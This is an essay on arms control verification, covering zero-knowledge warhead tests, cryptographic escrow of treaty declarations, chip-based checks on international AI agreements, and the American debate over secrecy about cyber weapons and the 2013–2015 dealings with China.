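Many scholars blame domestic politics for the failure of arms control, since hawks can block a treaty that a government wants. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves mostly disagree about how likely the other side is to cheat. If inspections were harmless, a government could demand enough of them to satisfy its most suspicious hawk. This argument works well against critics who worry about cheating, but less well against politicians who oppose any deal with an enemy or generals who would lose money and influence if a treaty worked.

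Other historians point to American leaders who believed in nuclear superiority and wanted to keep it. Coe and Vaynman answer that even these leaders should have preferred unequal limits, which would have kept the United States ahead at a lower cost. But the other side has to accept such limits, and the Soviet Union did not want to freeze its missiles in 1964, when it was behind. In the model, A could compensate B with more of what they are disputing, but real governments seldom trade territory for missile limits.

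Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control with Russia and China is impossible because they want to overturn the international order that the United States wants to keep. SALT I and the INF treaty are evidence against so broad a claim, since the Soviet Union also opposed the American order. Coe and Vaynman go to the other extreme and argue that hostile aims do not matter if monitoring is good enough.

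The years before the First World War are a problem for that argument. Britain and Germany were competing to build battleships, and each could count the other's fairly well from outside, although the British had a scare in 1909 about secret German construction. Talks in 1912 still failed, largely because Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in a European war and Britain would not give one. Japan's departure from the naval treaties in 1936 also had more to do with its leaders' aims than with any loss of monitoring.

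Coe and Vaynman did not examine the Anglo-German case. They chose Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War because these cases differ in period, weapons and type of government, and the theory fits all three reasonably well. The arms races in those settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That share shows that the cases mattered, but not how much of the spending better monitoring could have prevented.

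Their evidence also comes largely from what officials said about inspections, and an official who dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always say that inspections would be dangerous. The American records are much fuller than the Soviet ones, so the account of the Soviet side relies more on memoirs. The cases are good evidence that fear of exposure has blocked particular kinds of inspection, but much weaker evidence that removing the fear would have been enough to produce a treaty.

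## Proving facts about weapons without revealing them

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two rivals can always make a deal if inspections reveal only whether a state is cheating. Few real inspections come close to being that limited, so physicists and cryptographers have tried to design checks that reveal a single fact. If they succeed, a state may not always have to choose between disclosure and secrecy.

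### Telling two missiles apart

The INF treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25. The two looked alike from outside, so the Soviets could have hidden an SS-20 in a canister declared to hold an SS-25. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, and nuclear warheads give off neutrons that pass through the wall of a canister. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how experts built a neutron detector that could tell the two missiles apart. Inspectors could identify the missile while learning very little about how its warhead worked.

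At the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, American inspectors used an X-ray machine called CargoScan to check missiles leaving by rail. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the treaty would end both countries' right to monitor each other's factory gates if, after its second year, the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling missiles "outwardly similar" to the banned ones.

CargoScan was an American X-ray machine, and an X-ray image can show more than a missile's type, so Moscow had to be sure that it revealed no more than the treaty allowed. In March 1990 a missile left Votkinsk while the two sides were still arguing about whether CargoScan was ready. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* calls this the "Votkinsk missile crisis". Secretary of State James Baker intervened, and the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the American protest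 was probably the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two governments then agreed on changes that met Soviet concerns without weakening the check, and the machine was working by the end of the month.

### Recognising a warhead without seeing its design

A treaty that cut warheads instead of missiles would be harder to verify. If a state hands over ten objects for destruction, its rival will want to know that they are real warheads. But an inspector who measured a warhead closely enough to be sure would also learn how to build one.

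An older solution, called an information barrier, was to put a computer between the measurement and the inspector. The computer analyses the secret readings and turns on a green light if the object passes or a red light if it fails. From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a check that confirmed only that an object contained at least a minimum amount of plutonium of roughly the right kind.

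Both sides have to trust the computer, which might have a hidden circuit that leaks the readings to the inspector or turns on the green light for a fake. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, adds that a state that knows the thresholds also knows which fakes will pass.

The same three researchers published their alternative in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The conference paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, pouring the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and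 checks that they match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair. If each bag held 60 marbles and each bucket 4,815, Bob now counts 4,875 in both. He knows that the bags held the same number, but he can't work out what it was because he never counted the tenth pair before Alice added the bags' marbles.

In the warhead test, the inspector compares an object with a reference warhead, which might come from a missile that the inspector picked at random. A beam of neutrons passes through the object towards a set of detectors. Each detector is a tube of gel full of tiny droplets, and a fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble. Fewer neutrons get through the denser parts of a warhead, so the bubbles would normally form a picture of its insides. To prevent this, the host (the state that owns the warhead) privately exposes the tubes beforehand, so that they already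 contain the negative of that picture. With made-up numbers for three of the tubes, the test works like this:

| | Behind the core | Behind the casing | Beside the warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubbles the host adds beforehand | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| Bubbles from a genuine warhead | 500 | 900 | 1,200 |
| **Total the inspector sees** | **1,200** | **1,200** | **1,200** |
| Bubbles from a fake with a lighter core | 650 | 900 | 1,200 |
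| **Total the inspector sees** | **1,350** | **1,200** | **1,200** |

A genuine warhead should produce a count of 1,200 bubbles in every tube, the same as if no object had been in front of the tubes. The two sides agreed on that number in advance, so the inspector learns nothing from seeing it. Real counts vary at random, typically by about 35 (the square root of 1,200). The size of this variation also reveals nothing, because it is the same in every tube no matter how many of the bubbles came from the host and how many from the warhead measurement. The fake's extra 150 bubbles are too many to be due to chance.

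The host could try to cheat by preparing a negative of the fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at the last moment which set of tubes goes with which object. If the host presents one real warhead and one fake, each with its own negative, the inspector has a 50 percent chance of mismatching them and exposing the fraud. The fraud would survive five rounds about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵), in line with the 95 percent confidence that slides by Glaser (2015) give for five rounds.

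*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) calculates the odds of undetected cheating for larger groups. If nine of ten objects are fake and the test misses a mismatch 10 percent of the time, the host has a 19 percent chance of escaping detection in a single round. This is the sum of the chance that the one real warhead receives the one genuine negative (0.1) and the chance that it does not but the test misses the mismatch (0.9 × 0.1).

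They also built the system, using aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead and a row of seven detectors. When the hidden object matched the reference, the result was flat, apart from random variation. The detectors clearly exposed three of the four altered arrangements. In the fourth, an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, and a matching object would produce such a result by chance 1.3 percent of the time. An inspector who rejected only results with a probability below 1 percent would have accepted the altered object.

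Fast neutrons are also bad at telling similar materials apart, so a host could keep its weapons-grade plutonium and submit reactor-grade plutonium in the same shape. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) describes a test of a method meant to solve this with high-energy photons. Each isotope (variety of an element) absorbs these photons at its own energies. The photons passed through the object and then hit a foil. In a real inspection, the foil would contain the same materials as a warhead in amounts that only the host knew. An inspector could compare the signals from two objects but could not separate the object's effect on a signal from the foil's. The method distinguished depleted uranium from lead. It isn't strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees a detailed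 signal and nobody can be certain that the foil hides everything.

Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, showed that slower neutrons could reveal differences in both isotopes and shape. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, replaced the computer that records such measurements with about 500 ordinary electronic parts, large enough for either side to X-ray or take apart. Their device counts neutrons in only two short windows of time and discards the rest. Uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, absorbs many of the neutrons that arrive in one window and few in the other. The ratio between the two counts was 0.37 for highly enriched uranium and 0.48 for depleted uranium, a gap six times the measurement error. The team has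 not yet tested the device on plutonium or on anything shaped like a real warhead. They also note that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another.

The test also depends on the reference warhead being real. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a Sandia National Laboratories review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, points out that the objects could all match and still all be empty containers. Even if both sides trust the reference at the start, they have to guard it between inspections so that nobody can replace it.

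A failed test reveals part of the secret, even if the failure is accidental. If the object is slightly out of position, its edges will show up in the result. If the neutron beam fails to switch on, the inspector will see the whole negative, from which an expert could reconstruct the picture. This risk may deter a host from cheating, but a faulty machine could also expose an honest host's design.

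### A sealed list that opens in stages

A warhead test covers only the objects that a state presents. A rival needs a list to find out about the others. North Korea has refused to provide one, partly because it could serve as a list of targets. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes that North Korea write a complete list at the start but reveal it a little at a time.

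Their method uses a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes a secret statement without revealing it. A hash function produces the code from the text. Changing a single letter of the text gives a completely different code, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the code or to find two texts with the same code. The procedure has six steps:

1. The state lists every site and what is there.
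2. It adds a long random number to each entry and hashes the result. Without the random number, a rival could guess likely entries, hash each guess and look for a match.
3. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one code is left. This arrangement is a hash tree, and the final code is its root.
4. It gives the root to its rival. A 256-bit root fits on one line of paper and commits the state to the whole list.
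5. When it is ready to reveal a site, it hands over that entry, the random number and the few other hashes needed to recalculate the root. If the rival gets the same root, the entry was in the original list.
6. Inspectors visit the site to see whether the entry is true.

A list of 1,000 entries needs a tree with ten levels, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Proving that one entry belongs to the list therefore takes ten hashes, one per level, and these reveal nothing about the other 999 entries. An entry can also have layers, so the state might open a site's location and type first and leave the number of warheads sealed until just before an inspection.

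If 5 percent of the 1,000 entries are false and the rival picks 60 at random for opening and inspection, inspectors have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one false entry. But Philippe and colleagues expect that North Korea might want to choose the order in which entries are opened, in which case it could open the true ones first. Random checks would also probably miss a single lie, since 60 checks would have only a 6 percent chance of finding one false entry among 1,000.

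The larger problem is that the list may have been incomplete from the start, and a commitment shows only that nobody has changed it since. A state with 60 warheads could commit to a list of 20, open every entry on request and pass every inspection.

To make omissions riskier, the proposal lays a grid of points about a mile apart over the map of North Korea. Each of the 151,200 points gets an entry, even if nothing is there. If the United States suspects a hidden site, it gives North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea has to open that entry. If the site is on the list, inspectors can visit it later. If it isn't, North Korea has to allow a special inspection immediately and cannot claim to have declared the site all along.

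This helps only with places the United States already suspects. North Korea also learns from each question what American intelligence has noticed, and each honest "yes" confirms a target for the United States, so both would probably want to limit the number of questions.

The root also doesn't help set the terms of a deal. Truman wanted to know where a cut would leave the United States before he agreed to it, and he could not have learned that from a line of random-looking characters. A state could reveal its totals first and keep the locations sealed. Its rival could then negotiate over those totals, and the state could not revise them later to get better terms.

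Stockpiles also change after a state has committed to its list. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "passport" for each warhead. Whenever a warhead moves, undergoes maintenance or reaches the end of its life, its owner sends the rival a new commitment, with a zero-knowledge proof that the change followed the treaty's rules. A rule might require a rail journey between two sites to take 72 to 80 hours. If a blizzard delayed the train, the owner would have to declare an exception and explain it. The rival can later ask the owner to reveal selected details, but until then it does not even know how many warheads there are.

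The system combines an American hash function with a Russian one, because each country suspects that the other's might contain a hidden weakness. Perry's team showed a prototype to the State Department in 2023. The system relies on the databases that both countries already use to track their warheads. Perry argues that these are likely to be accurate, since a government that loses track of its own warheads risks theft or worse. That is a good reason to trust the entries a government makes, but the government could still leave some warheads out of the database and track them on paper.

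### Why states distrust outside monitors

Governments could avoid much of this mathematics if a neutral body saw everything and reported only whether each side was complying, but states have good reasons to distrust such a body, as the CIA's use of UN inspections in Iraq showed. Neutral suppliers of equipment can be compromised too. For decades the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold encryption machines to governments around the world, and could read many of their messages. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear powers to help other countries build a bomb, so they can hardly show a warhead's design to an agency with international staff.

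Even an honest outside inspector may fail to convince a government. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, but the United States invaded later that month.

A neutral observer could watch an inspector choose the detectors at random and confirm the bubble counts without learning anything about a genuine warhead. Marleau and colleagues think other countries would want some confirmation like this, because two governments could collude to fake a successful test. In ordinary cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces only the person who took part, because a transcript is easy to forge.

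Rivals can also check each other's equipment without a neutral supplier. Kowitt and colleagues describe a procedure in which the inspecting side provides several copies of a device and the host takes apart all but two. If two of ten copies were rigged, the host would have a 1 in 45 chance of leaving exactly those two intact.

### What carries over to software

A hash function works on any file, so a state could commit to a list of software flaws as easily as to a list of missile sites. If two states exchanged such lists, commitments would stop either from changing its list after seeing the other's. But revealing an entry would still let the rival repair the flaw. In principle, a state could give a zero-knowledge proof that it could break into a certain program. The proof would hide the method, but it would normally have to name the program, so the rival would know where to look.

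AI models are also hard to test. Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms inspectors have relied on physical measurements that independent experts can check, such as neutron counts. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will do something harmful. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, but not yet well enough to produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

Code is harder to count than warheads because copying it takes almost no effort or material. Every bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of enriched uranium, and a state that destroys one in front of inspectors has one fewer. An AI model is a set of files, so a state that deletes it in front of inspectors may still have a copy elsewhere, and no proof about the deleted files can rule that out.

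Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore concentrate on the chips that run the models. They consider rules on work that uses thousands of advanced AI chips for several months, such as a rule that developers must test a powerful new model for certain dangers before releasing it widely. A verifier would have to check that a state's declared use of its chips was accurate and followed the rules, and that it was not using other chips in secret. They suggest six ways to gather evidence:

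| Source of evidence | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Chip makers have yet to adopt thoroughly vetted designs |
| Taps on the network | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Nobody can yet reliably verify from this data that the chips did only the declared work |
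| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use, for example, to estimate how much work the chips did | Needs suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and better ways to spot faked work |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Loyal staff may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions in what staff tell them | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and interception | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

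Suppose power meter readings suggest that a data centre did 100 units of computing in a month, but its owner has declared only 80. The owner has to account for the other 20. To check the declared 80, a small group of computers that both governments guard could repeat a random sample of the work and report only whether the results matched. The rival would not need to see the model or the data used to train it.

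Baker and colleagues think each of the six could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own. For now, they expect that a determined state could get around the technical ones, and many of the devices do not exist yet. Governments could start using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence much sooner, but nobody knows how well these would work against a state determined to hide something.

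A state could leave chips out of its AI declaration, just as it could leave weapons off a list. A data centre with many thousands of chips needs a large building and a lot of electricity, so satellites have some chance of finding it. But a finished model can run on far fewer chips than it took to train. A state could train a model openly and within the rules, then secretly run a copy on a cluster too small for the monitoring to cover.

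## The American debate over cyber-weapon secrecy

Nobody has found a practical way to prove facts about a cyber weapon without weakening it, so a government that wants to reassure a rival has to rely on unproven statements. The American government has said little about its own cyber weapons, and leakers and journalists have published more than officials have. Since at least 2009, Americans have argued over whether this secrecy protects the country.

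### What the government kept secret and how it came out

The best-known American cyberattack became public by accident. In *The Perfect Weapon*, a talk about his book of that name, the reporter David Sanger (2019) describes how President George W. Bush approved the operation, code-named Olympic Games, that produced Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges. American officials tested the worm in Tennessee on a model of the Iranian plant, using centrifuges that Libya had surrendered, and brought the wreckage to the White House to show Bush. In the summer of 2010 the worm spread across the internet. Analysts found that it acted only on groups of 164 machines, and reporters who followed Iran's nuclear programme knew that Iran arranged its centrifuges in groups of that size.

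Sanger published an account of the operation in 2012, and the government opened a leak investigation. James Cartwright, a retired general and formerly the second-highest officer in the American military, pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to the investigators, and President Barack Obama later pardoned him. Officials still would not confirm the attack itself. The New York Times' *U.S. Tries Candor to Assure China on Cyberattacks* (2014) called it "still unacknowledged" nearly four years after the code became available online for anyone to study.

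In October 2012 Obama signed PPD-20, a classified directive on cyber operations. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, refused a freedom-of-information request for the text, according to the campaign group EPIC (2013). The White House's *Fact Sheet on Presidential Policy Directive 20* (2013) confirmed that the directive existed but gave only general principles. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the full text in June 2013. The directive told officials to draw up a list of potential foreign targets. The Guardian report excerpted in the Atlantic Council's *Obama Orders US to Draw Up Overseas Target List for Cyber-Attacks* pointed out that the published summary had left this out. The directive also required the president to approve any operation likely to have significant consequences, which McClatchy's *Obama orders list of foreign cyber targets*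 (2013) lists as deaths, retaliation against the United States, damage to property, and serious harm to foreign policy or the economy.

The directive listed rules but did not describe any software flaws, so a reader could not have used it to disable an American weapon. Other documents Snowden leaked were more damaging because they named networks the NSA had entered, including those of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei.

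In August 2018 President Donald Trump replaced PPD-20 with another classified document, NSPM-13. Reuters' *Trump loosens limits on when U.S. can deploy cyber weapons* (2018) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that he had reversed Obama's requirement for elaborate consultation between agencies before an attack. The White House would not show the new rules even to Congress. Jim Langevin, a Democrat who chaired the relevant House subcommittee, told Roll Call that he could not recall a president withholding such a significant document. Congress passed a law ordering the White House to hand it over, and members of the House Armed Services Committee read it in March 2020, according to C4ISRNET's *After tug of war, White House shows cyber memo to Congress* (2020). They read it in private, so foreign governments learned nothing from the disclosure. Langevin complained that it had taken more than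 17 months, but said he was now more confident that the necessary checks were in place.

The government has been more open about how it handles software flaws. An agency that finds a zero-day can keep it for spying or attack, or report it to the maker, who will then fix it for everyone, including America's rivals. Officials choose through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and for years they said very little about how it worked.

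In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published several of the tools the NSA had lost. In May North Korean hackers used one of them in WannaCry, a worm that disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. That November the White House published the rules of the process, which The Washington Times (2017) described as the government's first public explanation of how it makes the choice.

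When deciding whether to disclose a cybersecurity flaw, officials from several departments weigh how widely people use the affected product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and what the government would gain by keeping it secret. The NSA provides the secretariat, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*, even though it also wants to use the flaws. Each year, officials have to review every decision to keep a flaw secret, as *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws* explains. The rules exempt some flaws that partners have shared in confidence.

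The first annual figures to become public, in early 2025, showed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws to software makers or the public in the 2023 fiscal year. The figures did not include the number of flaws it had kept secret. The government would have disclosed about 90 percent of the flaws it considered if it had kept four, but only about 9 percent if it had kept 400. Although outsiders know how the government is supposed to decide, they cannot tell whether it usually discloses flaws or keeps them.

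### The case for saying more

*Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics Regarding U.S. Acquisition and Use of Cyberattack Capabilities* (2009), edited by Owens, Dam and Lin, is the report of a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science. The committee, which used no classified material, found that secrecy had held back public debate and congressional oversight, and that this made officials more likely to set policy for narrow or short-term reasons.

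The committee also explained why silence could be dangerous in a crisis. Spies and attackers break in the same way, so a government that finds a foreign program on its networks may mistake spying for an attack. The committee wanted the United States to publish a policy on cyberattack, regularly tell congressional leaders about the attacks it carried out, and work with other countries on transparency. It did not call for disarmament, and said that the United States should keep and acquire effective cyberattack capabilities.

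Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, sat on that committee. In Lawfare's *Thoughts on USG Candor to China on Cyber*, he wrote that greater American candour towards China may be "a necessary precondition to genuine progress" on norms for both spying and attack. Without it, he argued, rivals will assume the worst, and may expand their own cyber forces to keep pace or interpret an American operation as uncharitably as possible and escalate.

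Goldsmith's claim, which he introduced with "it may be", was about disclosing what a government does, or might do, with its cyber weapons. It was narrower than Dean Acheson's claim in 1951, which was about disclosing the weapons themselves. Goldsmith thought the United States could gain from candour even if China offered nothing in return, because Chinese officials who understood American doctrine would be less likely to misread an American operation.

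Sanger makes two further arguments, the first of which is about deterrence. He told CBS News in *Should the U.S. intelligence community be more open about cyber operations?* that a government that never talks about what it can do, or how it might respond, deters nobody. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he gave the example of Russia, which broke into unclassified systems at the White House and the State Department before it attacked the Democratic Party in 2016. The Obama administration did not publicly name Russia for the earlier break-ins or punish it, and Sanger thinks President Vladimir Putin concluded that he could go further. But this example is mostly about silence over Russia's attacks, since the United States could have named Russia without revealing any weapon of its own.

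Sanger also argues that secrecy makes American proposals look hypocritical. IT World Canada quotes him as writing that the United States cannot expect Russia and Iran to stop planting malware in its power grid unless it will discuss giving up what it has planted in theirs. According to Sanger, Obama had worried that other countries would cite the attack on Iran to justify their own. Iran later wiped 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Sanger treats this as proof that Obama was right, although the recent sabotage of its centrifuges gave Iran reason enough to retaliate without a precedent.

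Sanger's two arguments can conflict. Officials who describe their weapons to frighten a rival may persuade it to build more, and Goldsmith wanted candour partly to prevent such a buildup.

### The case for silence

In *Wishful Thinking Department* (2014), Paul Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, wrote that he was "all for secrecy about military doctrine in this domain" and expected nothing in return from China. He added that if the government was going to brief Chinese officers, it might give the American public the same briefing. Goldsmith replied that Washington may want to tell China where its red lines are without telling its other adversaries, which it cannot do if it also tells the public.

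According to Sanger, American intelligence officials believe that any discussion of cyber capabilities helps an enemy adjust its defences. They also dislike agreements that would restrict a future president's options. One American plan, Nitro Zeus, would have shut down networks in Iranian cities if the nuclear talks had failed and a war had followed. A promise never to attack electricity grids would have ruled out part of that plan. This second objection is to limits more than to disclosure, and a government could hold it even if its rivals already knew about every weapon.

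Officials also say they lose useful tools under the present system. When the White House published its rules on software flaws, its cybersecurity coordinator, Rob Joyce, said the government had given up "some really exquisite capabilities" to make American systems safer, according to FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017). He said it had kept others because national security required them, but nobody outside the government can check either statement.

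Both sides of the debate can cite the Shadow Brokers case. The stolen tools did enormous damage once other people had them, which supports officials who fear losing control of what they know. But the NSA lost the tools while it was trying to keep them secret. It had reportedly used the flaw behind WannaCry for years before Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and many computers still lacked the fix when WannaCry struck two months later. If the NSA had told Microsoft earlier, it would have lost a valuable source of intelligence, but the hospitals that WannaCry hit would have had more time to install the fix.

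Herb Lin, who directed the 2009 study, doubted that cyber weapons follow the usual pattern of an arms race. In Lawfare's *On Cyber Arms Control (Apropos of the New York Times Editorial)*, he argued that a state collects as many zero-days as it can, however many its rival has. If he is right, revealing the size of the American stock would not lead a rival to collect fewer, so disclosure would do little to slow the build-up Goldsmith feared. It could still help prevent one side from misreading the other's operations. Lin also thought that a limit on destructive cyber weapons would have to limit spying too, and that no country would accept this.

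A state can photograph a rival's missile silos by satellite, but it usually has to break into the rival's military networks to monitor its cyber forces without its help. Borghard and Lonergan point out that a rival who finds the intruder may not be able to tell whether the intruder is checking compliance or preparing an attack. They recommend confidence-building measures, such as better communication between rivals, as a more realistic first step than a treaty.

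### The briefing for China

The Obama administration tried a small version of what Goldsmith recommended. In December 2013, Christopher Painter of the State Department and Eric Rosenbach of the Pentagon briefed the Chinese in Beijing on American cyber doctrine, according to The Washington Times (2014). Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel told officers at China's National Defense University on 8 April 2014 that the Pentagon had never before given Chinese representatives such a briefing (Hagel, 2014, *Remarks by Secretary Hagel in a Question-And-Answer Session*).

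The Pentagon planned to more than triple its cyber force to 6,000 people by the end of 2016, and The New York Times reported that officials wanted to calm Chinese fears about the expansion. Their model was the Cold War exchanges in which Washington and Moscow explained when they might use nuclear weapons. The officials also hoped that China would describe the military units that they blamed for attacks on American companies. The radio host Steve Inskeep, introducing a report by NPR's Tom Bowman (2014), summed up the approach as giving something to get something.

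Painter and Rosenbach told the Chinese who was responsible for cyber operations in the American government, how the Pentagon was organising its new teams, and what policies governed them. They also summarised the Pentagon's cyber activities. A Pentagon spokesman said that they had disclosed nothing classified, which would have excluded the tools themselves, the flaws they relied on and the networks the United States had already entered. In terms of the five levels of disclosure, the briefing covered the existence of the capability, some of the doctrine for using it, and the number of people who would work on it.

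Hagel said in Beijing that he had urged China to do the same, but it had not. An American official told The Washington Times that China had denied carrying out large-scale cyber espionage. The Chinese defence minister, Chang Wanquan, said at a press conference with Hagel that the military's "defense activity" in cyberspace obeyed the law and would not threaten others. The newspaper took this as a rare admission that the Chinese military had a cyber programme.

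John Tkacik, a former State Department official, called the briefing dangerously naive. He also argued that it might conflict with an American law restricting what the Pentagon can share with the Chinese military. He did not explain what China could do with unclassified doctrine that it could not have done before, and the briefing probably did almost no harm to the United States.

### Why China did not reciprocate

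Snowden's leaks had made the full text of PPD-20 public six months before the briefing. The Jamestown Foundation's *Cyber Transparency for Thee, But Not For Me* suggests that Chinese leaders therefore saw little reason to offer anything in return for what they could read online. This probably weakened the American offer, but it can't be the whole explanation. Adam Segal notes in *What Briefing Chinese Officials on Cyber Really Accomplishes* that long before Snowden, American officials had been asking the Chinese military for more openness, with little success. Visiting Americans complained that China kept showing them outdated equipment at the same few bases, while the United States flew Chinese visitors to its aircraft carriers.

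China also had more than war plans to hide. The Jamestown Foundation argues that the Chinese military units Washington wanted to hear about were stealing industrial secrets for Chinese companies. An honest description of how those units were structured would have helped American investigators. The United States kept its military doctrine and its spying somewhat more separate, at least on paper, so it could describe its doctrine without revealing much about its spying.

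Segal thought the briefing had more to do with deterring China than reassuring it. Chinese officials saw their country as the weaker side in cyberspace and believed that strong states use transparency to show off. The Jamestown Foundation adds that Chinese military writers thought the attacker had the advantage in cyberspace, which made surprise especially valuable to the weaker side. A Chinese listener who heard that a rival was tripling its cyber force but would use it with restraint could easily have paid more attention to the growth than to the promise of restraint.

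China also could not verify what it heard. Goldsmith asked why either government would believe such a briefing from the other. He could think of no way for a state to demonstrate limits on its cyber operations except to let its adversary live in its networks. This problem helps explain why the briefing changed few minds in Beijing. The overlap with industrial spying and the value of surprise better explain why China said so little, since it could easily have given Washington an unverifiable briefing of its own.

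These are outsiders' interpretations, most of them written within days or weeks of Hagel's visit, and the experiment was short. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and China suspended the two governments' working group on cyber issues. The episode shows that a disclosure about doctrine that gave away little did not draw a quick reply, but nobody has tested what a disclosure that gave away more would do.

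### The 2015 understanding

In September 2015, 17 months after Hagel's speech, Obama and Xi Jinping announced a limit on cyber operations without either side first disclosing its tools. Each government promised not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also agreed to help each other investigate cybercrime and to hold regular meetings of senior officials, but they did not sign a treaty or arrange inspections.

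The promise limited the purpose of spying but let each side keep its tools and its access to the other's networks. Earlier that year, the American government had discovered that hackers had stolen background records on more than 21 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances. American officials suspected China. The promise would not have prohibited that theft, because the records were useful to an intelligence service rather than a company.

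Beijing could promise not to steal trade secrets without confessing to anything, because it had always denied doing so. Washington said that it did not spy for its companies either, so it gave up little by making the same promise. The important disclosures beforehand were American statements about China. The 2014 charges identified the five officers and their unit, and named victims such as US Steel. Soviet negotiators in the SALT talks had similarly worked from American figures for Soviet missiles. In August 2015 American officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions, and Xi sent a senior security official to Washington shortly before his own visit.

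American officials could also look for violations without entering a Chinese network, because the thefts took place on American companies' computers, which the companies or security firms they hired could examine. In this respect the understanding resembled a closed deal, although it limited spying rather than weapons.

The security firm FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins it attributed to groups based in China had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. The decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. The criminal charges may have contributed, as may Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military, which took some of the work away from the units that had been doing it. FireEye could also count only the break-ins it found, so its figures could overstate the decline if the hackers had become more careful. For example, if investigators detect half of 100 break-ins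 in one year and a tenth of 50 in a later year, their count falls by 90 percent, from 50 to 5, while the actual number falls by half.

By November 2018 Joyce, who had moved to the NSA, was saying China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, though he also said attacks had dropped dramatically after 2015. The next month the United States charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence service. The promise probably reduced commercial theft for about two years. It then lost much of its effect as relations worsened and the two countries began a trade war.

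Lin had thought it highly unlikely that any country would limit its cyber espionage. China did so, at least for a while, because the limit covered spying for only one purpose. The understanding is also evidence against Goldsmith's precondition, since the two governments agreed on a norm without much new candour from either. A defender of Goldsmith's view could answer that Snowden's leaks had already provided that candour, and that the norm did not last because it rested on so little trust.

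### What governments say now

Governments have become more willing to talk about their cyber forces since 2014, but they still publish very little about the weapons:

| Country | What it has made public | What it keeps secret |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The structure of its main cyber force, which had 133 teams and about 6,200 people in 2018, and several strategies | The rules for approving attacks, and its tools and targets |
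| Britain | A 2023 paper on the principles its National Cyber Force follows | Details of individual operations |
| France | A 2019 outline of its military doctrine for cyberattack | The full doctrine and its tools |
| China | The existence of a separate Cyberspace Force, created in April 2024 | The force's size and budget, and its plans for attack |

The number of people on a cyber team is a poor measure of its weapons. Two teams of the same size may have very different stocks of software flaws, and a rival cannot tell from a team's size which networks it has already entered.

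United Nations talks have not obliged states to declare their cyber weapons or open their networks. A working group open to all members adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025, after about four years of talks. The report reaffirmed 11 voluntary norms from 2015, including norms against damaging other states' critical infrastructure in peacetime and in favor of reporting software flaws responsibly. The group also set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, to continue the discussion from 2026. Governments had also created a directory of officials to contact during a cyber incident. Russia had argued for a binding treaty, while the United States and most of its allies preferred voluntary norms and existing international law.

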